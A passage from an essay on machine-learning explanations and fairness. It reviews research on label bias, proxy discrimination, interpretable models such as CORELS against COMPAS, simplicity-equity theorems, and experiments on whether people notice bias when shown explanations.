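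Attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals are computed from a model and a set of cases, and their formulas don't include the quantity the developer cared about. Imagine two hospitals whose records agree on everything the algorithm sees, including every patient's costs. Black and white patients with equal costs are equally ill at the first hospital, but at the second the Black patients are sicker. Training on identical records with identical settings produces identical models, so the explanations will also be identical, however long they are. Yet only the second hospital has label bias. To detect it, someone has to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

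The explanation's length is therefore not the problem here. An explanation for a patient left out of the programme might truthfully cite low medical costs in the past year, which the reader would probably take as a sign of good health. Listing a hundred more variables would not correct that impression, but one sentence stating that the score predicts next year's medical costs would at least give the reader something to question.

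*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends looking for such problems with the Oracle Test, which other researchers devised. In this test, people imagine that a model predicts its label perfectly and consider what would still be wrong. At the hospital, a model that predicted cost perfectly would still have ranked Black patients below equally ill white patients.

### How history enters the records

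Guerdan and colleagues distinguish five kinds of error that can separate a label from the quantity of interest. The bank examples below are invented.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The label differs systematically from the quantity of interest | Staff pass some customers' late accounts to debt collectors sooner than others' |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Customers who received easier repayment terms defaulted less, so they look safer than they would be without help |
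| Selective labels | The outcome is known only for people who received a certain decision | The bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some people, so the outcome records represent groups unevenly | Loan officers refused most applicants from one district, so the files contain few of its residents |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | Officers approved women with short credit records only if they knew of a relative who would help with repayments |

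Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise only when a decision can affect the outcome that the model predicts. The asthma rule was a case of intervention effects, since intensive care had reduced the deaths in the model's training data. The last row shows that the error need not harm the group that faced discrimination. The women in the bank's files repaid with help that was not recorded in the files, so the model will underestimate the risk of lending to women with short credit records.

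These errors are hard to catch because developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes that were not used to train it. That test cannot detect faults in the records. Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a model on one outcome and checking it against several others that experts consider relevant, much as Obermeyer and colleagues checked cost predictions against illness.

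An accurate attribution can suggest that someone offends more when they probably offend less. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because fewer offences there lead to the same record. But heavy policing also makes a future arrest more likely. In their simple illustrative model, if neighbourhood has no effect of its own on offending, one standard deviation more policing predicts 0.37 standard deviations more future arrests but 0.08 standard deviations less future offending among people with equal records. A model trained on arrests would raise this person's risk score because of the neighbourhood. An explanation that said so would describe the model correctly but mislead anyone who took the score as a measure of behaviour.

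Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that removing such a variable improves prediction of the true outcome if the prediction is linear in the variable and, with the other variables held fixed, its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. They also tested the idea on an artificial copy of the hospital data. They kept future cost as the label but removed past costs and demographic variables, which left 128 of the 150 variables. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients with serious health needs and more Black patients than the full model did. Choosing variables carefully can therefore reduce label bias, even though naming the variables does not reveal that bias.

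How much a biased label affects decisions depends on the other variables. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* took members of a disadvantaged group who had a positive outcome, such as a high income, and relabelled some of them as negative in the training data. It then measured the difference between groups in how often the model recognised people who really had that outcome. The table gives results for three of the paper's datasets. Its last column shows how well the other variables predict a person's group, measured by AUC.

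| Data | Labels unchanged | One fifth relabelled | All relabelled | AUC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 8 points | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Chest disease on X-rays (sex) | 1 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Employment (race) | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

A model can repeat an error that affects only women if its inputs show who is a woman. If they don't, the error lowers predictions for everyone and leaves a smaller gap between men and women. In the income data, relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners produced a gap of 21 points, the same as removing every woman from the training data. The experiment treats the original labels as correct, so it measures only the effect of the added bias. It also suggests that explanations naming strong proxies have a modest use, since they can show that a model could reproduce bias in its labels, even though they can't show whether the labels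 are biased.

Unequal conditions can produce a disparity even when the labels and records are accurate. For example, people in one district may have short credit records because lenders refused them loans in the past.

### Should an explanation include the society around a model?

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that some outputs need a "socio-structural explanation", which cites the institutions, norms and distribution of resources that surround a model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give only one A in a class of 50, and Mary gets it. Her good exam does not fully explain the grade, because other students could also have written good exams without getting an A. A full explanation has to mention the teacher's rule and that Mary's exam was the best.

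They then imagine a hiring model that keeps recommending men for executive jobs. SHAP attributes one man's higher score to his ten years of leadership experience, which add 0.4 points, while a woman's seven years add 0.2. Auditors who look further find that 85 per cent of the executives in the training data were men, and that the model deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career gap. Forty per cent of the women had gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10 per cent of the men, whose gaps averaged one year. The deduction therefore lowers women's scores by an average of 0.10 points and men's by 0.01. The socio-structural explanation is that society expects women to do most of the childcare, and the model treats the resulting gaps as a lack of qualification.

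An explanation of the model could have revealed some of this. The deduction for career gaps is part of the model, so a fuller list of variables with averages for each group would show it. A description of the training data would show how few of the executives were women. Readers need knowledge of society only to explain why women take longer breaks and were so rarely executives.

One reply to Smart and Kasirzadeh is that they expect a tool to do something it wasn't designed to do. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) separates explaining a model from explaining the part of the world it represents, as Rudin does, and argues that the two tasks need entirely different tools and assumptions. A model can predict well without distinguishing correlations from causes, but an explanation of the world has to distinguish them. On this view, SHAP worked as intended in the hiring example,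 because it correctly showed how the model arrived at the two scores.

The reply is right about the tools, but it doesn't help the rejected woman, who wants to know whether the company treated her unfairly. Smart and Kasirzadeh show that an accurate account of the model can leave her question unanswered, but they don't show that every explanation should include an account of society. They acknowledge that such accounts require sociological expertise and are not always useful.

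The hospital study shows how much harder it is to establish causes in society. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the difference in costs directly, but relied on other research for its possible causes. These include trouble with transport or childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive Black patients. In one trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. The hospital data do not show how much each cause contributed. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the lower costs to historical exclusion and underinvestment with more confidence than this evidence supports. The manufacturer could reduce the bias without knowing why costs were lower, because it only needed to know that cost was a worse measure of need for Black patients.

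Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, take a position between the two. They argue that to understand why a model has the rules it has, people need an explanation of how developers built it as well as of the model itself. This seems the most practical answer for label bias. Someone chose to predict cost and could have written that decision down, whereas the reasons for unequal medical costs may stay in dispute for decades.

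### When named facts imply a protected attribute

Some background knowledge is precise enough to include in the explanation method itself. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) does this with abductive explanations, a strict form of the sufficient reasons described earlier. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the same decision for everyone who shares them. Dropping any one fact would break the guarantee. An algorithm finds such a set by starting with all the facts and removing them one at a time, putting a fact back if some possible applicant who shares the remaining facts would get a different decision. Removing the facts in a different order can give a different explanation, so one decision may have several.

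Sonna and Grastien apply the method to a small neural network trained on a simplified set of German credit records with ten yes-or-no variables. Yahya, an invented male applicant, gets a good rating. His explanation consists of his age group, his savings category, the short length of his last loan, his reason for borrowing (a car), and his marital status (single), but not his gender. These five facts guarantee the rating by themselves, so changing only his gender would not affect it, and a standard test for bias would find nothing.

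The researchers then add background knowledge from the dataset, in which no single woman borrows for a car, so anyone who is single and borrowing for a car must be a man. Yahya's explanation includes being single and borrowing for a car, so it applies only to men, although it never mentions gender. Without the added rule, nothing in the list would reveal this. Sonna and Grastien prove more generally that if the background knowledge does not mention the protected attribute, no variable counts as a proxy under their definition.

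They also prove that background knowledge can undermine a matched-pair test, which compares decisions on two cases that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute. Changing only Yahya's gender produces a single woman borrowing for a car, and according to the rule no such applicant exists. If we alter the model to refuse her and change nothing else, it fails the test because the two decisions differ, but every real applicant gets the same decision as before. Two models can therefore make identical decisions about all real people even though one passes the test and the other fails.

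The method has serious practical limits. It counts something as a proxy only when the facts make the protected attribute certain, so a postcode where 95 per cent of residents belong to one group would not qualify. Its rules are also only as reliable as the data behind them. Single women do borrow for cars, including Hawa, another invented applicant in the same paper.

Sonna and Grastien conclude that Yahya got his rating primarily because of his gender. The example does not establish this, because their definition of a biased decision requires every explanation of it to be biased, and they show only one. An explanation that applies only to men also does not prove that the model favours men, since women may qualify through other facts. They find that women of the same age group, savings category and loan length who are not single also get a good rating, so they judge the decision biased but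 fair. That verdict assumes, without testing, that single men who borrow for cars are equivalent to women who are not single.

### Explaining a disparity in place of a decision

Another approach starts from a gap between groups and looks for its causes. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and colleagues, 2025) describes ExDis, a system that searches a dataset for parts of the population where a gap is unusually large or reversed, and for factors that affect the two groups differently there. In one set of US records, 78 per cent of manual workers had health insurance, compared with 91 per cent of people in all occupations. Among people not native to the country, the figures were 65 and 84 per cent. Within that subpopulation, ExDis estimated that earning between $25,000 and $55,000 raised the chance of having insurance by 2 per cent for manual workers and lowered it by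 1 per cent for people in general.

To estimate such an effect, the system compares people with and without the factor who are alike in other relevant ways:

effect = average over Z of [ E(O | T = 1, Z, ψ) − E(O | T = 0, Z, ψ) ]

Here O is the outcome, T is 1 for people with the factor and 0 for people without it, ψ is the subpopulation, and Z stands for the confounders, the variables that influence both the factor and the outcome. Suppose age is the only confounder. Among younger manual workers, 60 per cent of those in the income band have insurance and 54 per cent of those outside it do. Among older manual workers, the figures are 80 and 82 per cent. If the two age groups are the same size, the estimated effect is the average of the two differences, (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 percentage points.

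The estimate is causal only under strong assumptions. The analyst must supply a diagram of which variables influence which, and an error in the diagram can lead to adjusting for the wrong ones. The data must include every important confounder. If people in the income band are more likely to work for large employers that offer insurance, and the records do not show employer size, the estimate for income will include the employer's effect. Every kind of person compared must also have some chance of having the factor and some chance of lacking it. In Yahya's dataset, nobody could estimate how being single affects women who borrow for cars, because none of those women are single.

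Even when these assumptions hold, Blau and colleagues miss an important kind of historical bias because they look only for factors that affect each group differently. Suppose a short credit record lowers everyone's chance of a loan equally, but past refusals have left one group with shorter records. The shorter records help produce the gap in loan approvals, but they would not count as an explanation because their effect is the same in both groups.

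The analyst also has to choose which outcome to examine. Someone at the hospital who looked for a racial gap in costs among patients with the same score would have found almost none, even though there was a racial gap in how ill those patients were.

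## Do models that are simple from the start avoid the problem?

A surrogate can misdescribe a model, and a list of top factors can leave things out, because the explanation is separate from the model. Rudin proposes dropping the separate explanation and using inherently interpretable models, such as a few rules or a small table of points, for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin argues that if an explanation reproduced a complex model exactly, nobody would need the complex model. An explanation that doesn't match the model exactly is wrong about some cases. A defendant who learns that an explanation matches the model 90 per cent of the time can't tell whether her own case is in the other 10 per cent.

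Rudin calls the common belief that simple models predict less well a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables such as income or past arrests. Such data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which also makes rankings of correlated variables unstable. A large, varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. Rudin offers this as a theory, not a proof, but some evidence fits it. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, entrants were supposed to build a complex model and then explain it, yet readable models predicted default just as well. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, but readable results helped the team correct faults in the data and predict much better. In the pneumonia project, however, neural networks predicted clearly better than logistic regression.

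### Three rules in place of 137 variables

Rudin's main evidence comes from criminal justice. Many US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. It draws on 137 variables, and its vendor keeps the calculation secret. Rudin compares it with a model that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

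*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared rule lists from CORELS with COMPAS on ten test samples. The rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a small difference given that accuracy varied by about 2 points between samples. COMPAS is an easy benchmark to match because experts designed it by hand instead of training it on data. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) made a stronger comparison by testing readable models against complex machine learning models on records from Florida and Kentucky. Several readable models predicted reoffending as well as the complex ones did, and some fit in a simple table.

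Clerical mistakes are also less likely with a short model. Rudin supposes that staff mistype 1 per cent of entries. If the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. A judge can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

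Other studies found trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and interpretability. Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, used parole data from Georgia and found no model that was best on all three. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, found that their decision trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models that met the same limit on disparity. *SoK* (2023), a survey of this research, concludes that the trade-off between fairness and interpretability is complex in practice and depends on the data.

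### What a reader can see in a short model

Reading the whole model works well when the model uses a protected attribute directly. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, give an example trained on Taiwanese credit card records. It predicts that a customer will default if her points total more than 10:

| Fact about the customer | Points |
|---|---|
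| Late payment in the most recent month | 5 |
| Late payment in the month before | 5 |
| Late payment four months before that | 2 |
| High payment in the earliest month | 2 |
| University education | 2 |
| Female | 2 |

A man whose only points come from the two most recent late payments scores 10, so the model predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record scores 12, so the model predicts that she will default. Anyone can find this unequal treatment by reading six lines. But a letter telling her the largest factors in her score might mention only the late payments.

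Reading the model works less well for finding bias that comes through an ordinary variable. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested a model that used only a defendant's age. The model was just as unfair as COMPAS by the measure that the news organisation ProPublica had used to accuse COMPAS of racial bias. The explanation "age" is as short and faithful as possible, but it doesn't reveal the racial gap. To find it, a reader would have to know that age is correlated with race in these records, or compare the results for each group. The CORELS rule lists have the same limitation. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted rearrest much more often for Black people than for white people.

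Rudin and colleagues argue that transparency is a form of fairness in its own right, because defendants can check the calculation and the public can debate it, but they don't claim that it removes such gaps. Their attempt to reconstruct COMPAS shows how secrecy makes the gaps harder to explain. The company's documentation describes a score that falls in a straight line as age rises, but in the Florida data the score appeared to fall more than twice as fast per year below 33 as above 50. ProPublica assumed a straight line in its analysis, so it may have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues can't confirm this without the formula.

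Once someone has measured a gap, a short model can be retrained to reduce it. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) reports a small set of rules trained on the same Florida data that was 67.2 per cent accurate. The two groups' rates of false alarms differed by 22 points and their rates of missed reoffenders by 20. A new set trained with a limit on these differences was 65.1 per cent accurate, and the gaps fell to 3.4 points and 1 point. Meeting a strict fairness limit sometimes required longer rule sets, however, and on census income data these contained about 60 rules and conditions on average.

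As with surrogates, a penalty on length can work against small groups, but here it makes the decisions worse, not the descriptions. In the comparison with COMPAS, each rule that CORELS added had to correct at least 0.5 per cent of all predictions. A rule that helped only a group making up 5 per cent of defendants would therefore have to correct at least 10 per cent of that group's predictions.

### Dropping the essay

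In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) analyse how people are affected when a model stops distinguishing between them. They assume that each applicant has a true value f, such as how well she would do at college, which depends on her characteristics but not on her group. A simple score sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some variables and ignores the rest, as when a developer drops variables or builds a short decision tree. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, which is the average true value of the people in it.

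One group, D, is disadvantaged relative to the other, A. Let μ(x, A) be the share of all applicants who belong to A and have characteristics x. The disadvantage condition is that

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D) whenever f(x) > f(x′)

The ratio of people in A to people in D rises with value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a score by its efficiency and equity at every possible number of places. Efficiency is the average true value of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from D.

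In their example, a college stops reading essays. It has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and D. Sixty of A's applicants and 30 of D's have high grades. Of these, 60 per cent in A and 30 per cent in D also have strong essays. An applicant's true value is 1 with high grades and a strong essay, 0.5 with high grades only, and 0 otherwise.

| Applicants | True value | Group A | Group D | A for each D |
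|---|---|---|---|---|
| High grades and strong essay | 1 | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| High grades only | 0.5 | 24 | 21 | 1.1 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 40 | 70 | 0.6 |

The last column rises with value, so the disadvantage condition holds. If the college drops the essay, all 90 applicants with high grades share a cell. Half of them have a true value of 1 and half 0.5, so each gets a score of 0.75. But their average true value is 0.80 in A and 0.65 in D. Group membership has no effect of its own, but it now helps to predict value because it carries information about the dropped essay.

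### Two theorems about simple scores

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple score of this kind, some other rule is at least as efficient and equitable for every number of places, and strictly better in both respects for at least one number.

The proof works by finding people whom the score misplaces at D's expense. If D has every kind of applicant in a cell that A has, the best kind is worth more than the cell's average, and some people of that kind belong to D. Ranking a few of these D applicants ahead of the rest of the cell raises both the average value of those admitted and D's share of admissions. If instead A has every kind that D has, moving a few of A's weakest applicants back has the same effect. The hardest case is a score that averages only over people from the same group. In that case, the disadvantage condition guarantees that some kind of applicant gets a higher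 score in A than in D, so D's applicants of that kind can be moved up, A's can be moved down, or both.

They also prove that when a simple score ignores group, its users have an incentive to add group back in. Splitting each cell by group always makes the score more efficient and less equitable, because under the disadvantage condition, A's average is higher than D's within any cell that mixes people of different value. For example, knowing an applicant's group would help a college that dropped essays from its score, but not one that read them.

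With 45 places and ties settled at random, the college would get these results:

| Ranking rule | Average value of those admitted | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 0.75 | 33% |
| Grades, but D's nine strong essays first | 0.78 | 41% |
| Grades and group | 0.80 | 0% |
| Grades and essays | 1.00 | 20% |

The second row improves on the first in both columns, as the first theorem implies. The third row shows the results when a college that cares only about efficiency acts on the incentive that the second theorem describes.

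The last row shows that the full model is not the fairer rule that the theorem guarantees. It admits the 45 applicants worth 1, only nine of whom are from D. Dropping the essay increases D's expected number of places from 9 to 15, but it halves the chance of admission for D's nine best applicants, all of whom the full model would admit.

The second rule is better on both counts because it uses group information. Without that information, the college could admit more strong writers only by replacing people who have high grades alone, and D makes up 20 per cent of the strong writers but 47 per cent of the people they would replace. If it ignores group, the college in this example therefore has to choose between efficiency and equity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend the use of group information partly by arguing that disadvantage often concerns things that decision-makers may legally consider,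 such as where someone grew up. But if the groups are defined by race or sex, a lender that ranked applicants this way would be treating them differently because of a protected attribute.

### Why a short model may prefer a proxy

The incentive to use group membership can be strong enough that a simple model uses it instead of variables that matter. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct an example, given here with round numbers. An applicant is qualified if she meets at least two of three conditions. Each condition holds, independently, for 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group D, and the groups are the same size. A decision-maker has places for half of the applicants and can look at only one fact about each. If he picks everyone who meets one chosen condition, 91 per cent of the intake is qualified. If he picks everyone in group A, 97 per cent is qualified, although group membership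 has no effect on qualification.

A developer who wants a very short model but isn't allowed to use group membership has a similar reason to choose a variable that tracks it closely, such as postcode, because that variable stands in for many others that the model leaves out. A reader can see that the model uses postcode, but not that postcode might have mattered much less in a longer model.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect their result to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. After these laws took effect, the racial gap in callbacks to job applicants grew significantly. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see criminal records.

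### How far the theorems reach

The theorems concern models, not explanations of models. A bank that uses 200 variables to make a decision and prints four reasons for it has not averaged anyone's score. The theorems would be relevant if staff started basing decisions on the four reasons.

The theorems also depend on a particular definition of simplicity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear formulas, because the average value of the people who share a score under such a formula may not equal that score. The theorems therefore do not cover the ordinary points table, one of the most common readable models. Rule lists and trees that ignore group membership fit the definition if each cell's score is the average value of the people in it.

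The disadvantage condition also requires more than a lower average for D. In an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, A's average value is 0.182 and D's is 0.174, but D has the higher average among people who share the same value of one variable. The averages are 0.825 for D and 0.72 for A at one value, and 0.05 and 0.047 at the other. In this case, adding group to a simple score helps D and improves efficiency.

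Finally, the theorems assume that the true value f is the right quantity to predict. In the artificial hospital data described earlier, removing some variables from a cost model helped Black patients. This does not contradict the theorems, because the model predicted cost rather than need. But it means that a longer model is not always better than a shorter one for a disadvantaged group.

### How much room similar models leave

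The theorems establish that a better rule exists, but not how much better it would be or whether anyone could find it. Langlade and colleagues measured how far disparities can vary among short models that are almost equally accurate. They used an optimisation program on samples of 500 people to find the models with the most extreme disparities in each direction. Each model's error had to stay within a set distance of the best model's. A distance of 20 per cent, for example, allowed an error up to one fifth of the way from the best model's error to that of a rule that always predicts the more common outcome.

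The table gives their results for points tables trained on the credit card records. It shows how much more often a model could predict default for women than for men, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model predicts default more often for men.

| Allowed distance from the best model | Up to 15 weights | Up to 9 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −5.9 to 16.0 | no such model |
| 5% | −7.7 to 18.5 | 1.7 to 9.8 |
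| 10% | −12.0 to 21.5 | 0.9 to 12.4 |
| 20% | −13.7 to 23.6 | −5.3 to 17.6 |

With 15 weights, a developer could choose a model with no gap and lose almost no accuracy. With nine weights and a limit of 5 or 10 per cent, even the model most favourable to women predicted default for them slightly more often than for men. Langlade and colleagues conclude that this disadvantage is certifiably inevitable for such models. But the figures are averages over five samples, and the lowest possible gap varied between samples with a standard deviation of about 11 points. With averages so close to zero and that much variation, at least one sample must have allowed a nine-weight model that favoured women. The gaps were also measured on the training data, so they might differ for new applicants.

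For predicting reoffending, models within 1 per cent of the best needed at least 14 weights. Five weights were enough to come within 20 per cent, but every five-weight model that did so predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for others, by at least 18.7 points on average. On income records, points tables with fewer than 20 weights always predicted high incomes more often for men than for women. But among people who actually had high incomes, a short table could correctly identify women more often than men, so the effect of brevity depends on which gap one measures.

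Langlade and colleagues suggest that if the law required a very short model, a firm could defend the resulting gap as a business necessity. This defence would be weak if a slightly longer model removed the gap and people could still read it. In the credit data, going from nine weights to 15 removed the gap.

They also tested decision diagrams, which work like decision trees but allow branches to rejoin. Among diagrams with only four decision points, those within 1 per cent of the best ranged from 18.1 points against men to 27.2 against women. But each decision point applied its own weighted formula, so a diagram with four of them may be harder to read than a table with nine weights.

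Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, removed the requirement for a readable model. They considered every possible way of assigning yes or no to the people in a dataset and looked for the assignment with the smallest gap in favourable decisions. On German credit records and a set of health records, eliminating the gap lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On income records, it lowered accuracy by slightly more than 2 points. Assignments chosen at random from those with acceptable accuracy were far less fair than the best, so a developer who considers only accuracy is unlikely to find a fair model by luck.

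Their method reverses the closest decisions first. Refusing an applicant who has a 52 per cent chance of repaying adds only 0.04 expected errors, because refusal is right 48 per cent of the time and approval 52 per cent. The method refuses such borderline applicants in the group with more approvals and approves them in the other. Like the college that ranks D's strong essays first, it needs each person's group as an input. It produces a list of individual decisions, and there may be no short rule that reproduces the list.

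## Do people notice bias when they read a short explanation?

The points table that counts being female as a sign of default is complete, but a reader will notice the unequal treatment only if they read it with that possibility in mind. Loan officers and applicants usually read explanations for other reasons, such as deciding whether to follow the model's advice. Several research teams have given people tasks like this with a model the researchers knew was biased, and recorded whether the participants noticed the bias.

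### Gender and women's colleges

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared direct gender bias with bias through a proxy in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They took about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and invented a gender for each borrower, so that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women had repaid on time. Some of their models received the borrower's gender, while others received an invented university instead. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which the model could use as a proxy for gender.

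The 350 participants, all US crowd workers, judged ten loan applicants and then ten more. For each applicant they saw the model's prediction, five ordinary facts such as occupation and loan amount, and either gender or university. In each set of ten, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. For 206 of the participants, a bar chart also showed how much each of the six facts had moved the prediction towards on-time or late repayment.

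The researchers did not mention fairness until participants had finished the first ten cases. They then asked them how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the system was fair across genders, and whether unfairness was a reason they had disagreed with it. They also calculated each participant's parity, which is the share of women the participant expected to repay on time divided by the share of men. The model's own parity was 0.67. The table shows how the chart changed these results in those ten cases.

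| Effect of adding the chart | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Participants citing unfairness | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Women judged likely to repay | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men judged likely to repay | −4 points (not significant) | 0 points |
| Parity | −0.13 | −0.10 |

The chart revealed the model's direct bias but not its bias through a proxy. In both cases, it also moved people's decisions towards the model's biased ones. Participants who saw the gender chart were much more likely to call the model unfair, but they also approved fewer women. With five women in each set, the 13-point drop amounts to about two fewer women approved for every three participants.

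Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a prediction instead of challenging it, and participants' written comments partly support this. People without the chart relied on their own views of universities, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College", while people with the chart tended to adopt the model's view, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The gender chart helped some people. Many wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, and those who mentioned it when judging a woman tended to predict repayment or stay neutral, but they were too few to offset the overall shift.

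The chart also raised accuracy slightly, by 4 points for gender and 2 for university. This is weak evidence that the chart helped, because women were worse borrowers in the invented data, so anyone who followed the biased model more closely would score as more accurate.

Shortening the explanation did not cause participants to miss the proxy. The chart showed only five of the model's 14 ordinary variables, but it always included the university, the only variable shown that was strongly related to gender. Participants saw it and read it as an ordinary fact about education, much as the refused applicant might read "type of occupation".

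### Telling people about the bias

Before the second set of ten, every participant learned that the model had approved women only about 65 per cent as often as men, and that a common rule of thumb sets the minimum at 80 per cent. About half of those in the university groups also saw how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, with postcode as a proxy for race given as the example.

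In the university groups without the chart, telling people only that the model was biased had no measurable effect. Adding the facts about the universities lowered the fairness rating by 0.42 but did not clearly change decisions. People knew the model was unfair, but they did not know how much the university had counted in any particular case.

The disclosures worked better alongside the chart. With the chart, telling participants only about the bias lowered the rating by 0.43 and raised parity by 0.10. Telling them about the universities as well lowered the rating by 0.66 and raised parity by 0.16, because they approved more women. In the gender group with the chart, the disclosure did not change the rating, which was already low. The share of women approved rose by 8 points, but the rise in parity was not statistically significant.

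Much of this improvement only offset the harm the chart had done. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had neither chart nor disclosure with people who had both. In the university groups, parity differed by 0.03, well within the range of chance. The combination made people more aware of the bias without making their decisions fairer than the prediction alone did. A lender that has to provide explanations anyway has good reason to add the disclosure, but the experiment gives no reason to add both the chart and the disclosure in the hope of fairer decisions.

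Even the improvement after the disclosure may not have been caused by it, because nobody judged a second set of applicants without a disclosure. All participants had just answered a question about fairness between genders, which could have made them more alert to bias. Practice might also have changed their decisions. Some people were unmoved by what they learned, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others could not remember which universities were women's colleges when they needed to know.

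A newer experiment put the warning next to each case. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with advice from an AI system, and with advice plus a chart of the system's ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. They report that the average gap between a participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 19 with advice and 14 with the chart.

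These figures are not good evidence that the chart helped. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. Tossing a coin for four Black and four white candidates would give an average gap of 27 points in either direction. With eight candidates from each group the average would be 20 points, and with sixteen it would be 14. Coin tosses reproduce the study's result for parole denials almost exactly, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers did not matter. The researchers also generated the advice and the charts artificially, so the charts did not describe a real model. Participants correctly named the group that the chart showed as disadvantaged only 60 per cent of the time, so people may miss even an explicit statement of bias.

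### Does overriding a suspicious model make decisions fairer?

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) studied what people do when they suspect bias. They asked 600 online participants whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. One group saw only a model's recommendation. A second group also saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third also saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as pronouns and "husband".

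The highlights came from two real models with separate vocabularies, but the researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed, so all three groups received the same 14 recommendations. Six were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes. The models classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

According to Gallaga's summary of the research, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw the gendered highlights overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw the job-related ones. This narrowed the gap between women and men in how often participants mistook professors for teachers. Without highlights, they made this error for 41.3 per cent of the women and 21.9 per cent of the men. Gendered highlights cut the gap from about 19 points to 10, while job-related highlights widened it.

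But people did not get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Accuracy was 59 per cent without highlights, 57 per cent with job-related highlights and 58 per cent with gendered ones, and these differences could easily be chance. Participants who distrusted the model reversed its right recommendations as well as its wrong ones. They mistook fewer women professors for teachers but more men, and an employer looking for professors would miss about as many as before. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values dividing errors equally between women and men for its own sake.

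Schoeffer and colleagues also show why fairness ratings are a poor measure of whether people have detected bias. Two groups saw identical recommendations, with the same stereotyped errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the model an average fairness rating of 3.53 when it highlighted job-related words and 2.54 when it highlighted gendered ones. The questions were mostly about the model's procedures, so it was reasonable to rate a model lower for using the word "husband". The higher rating is the problem, because people gave it to equally skewed results when the reasons looked relevant. Those who rated the model least fair overrode 52 per cent of its recommendations and those who rated it fairest overrode 31 per cent, but the first group was no better at picking out the mistakes.

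### Explaining one case or the whole model

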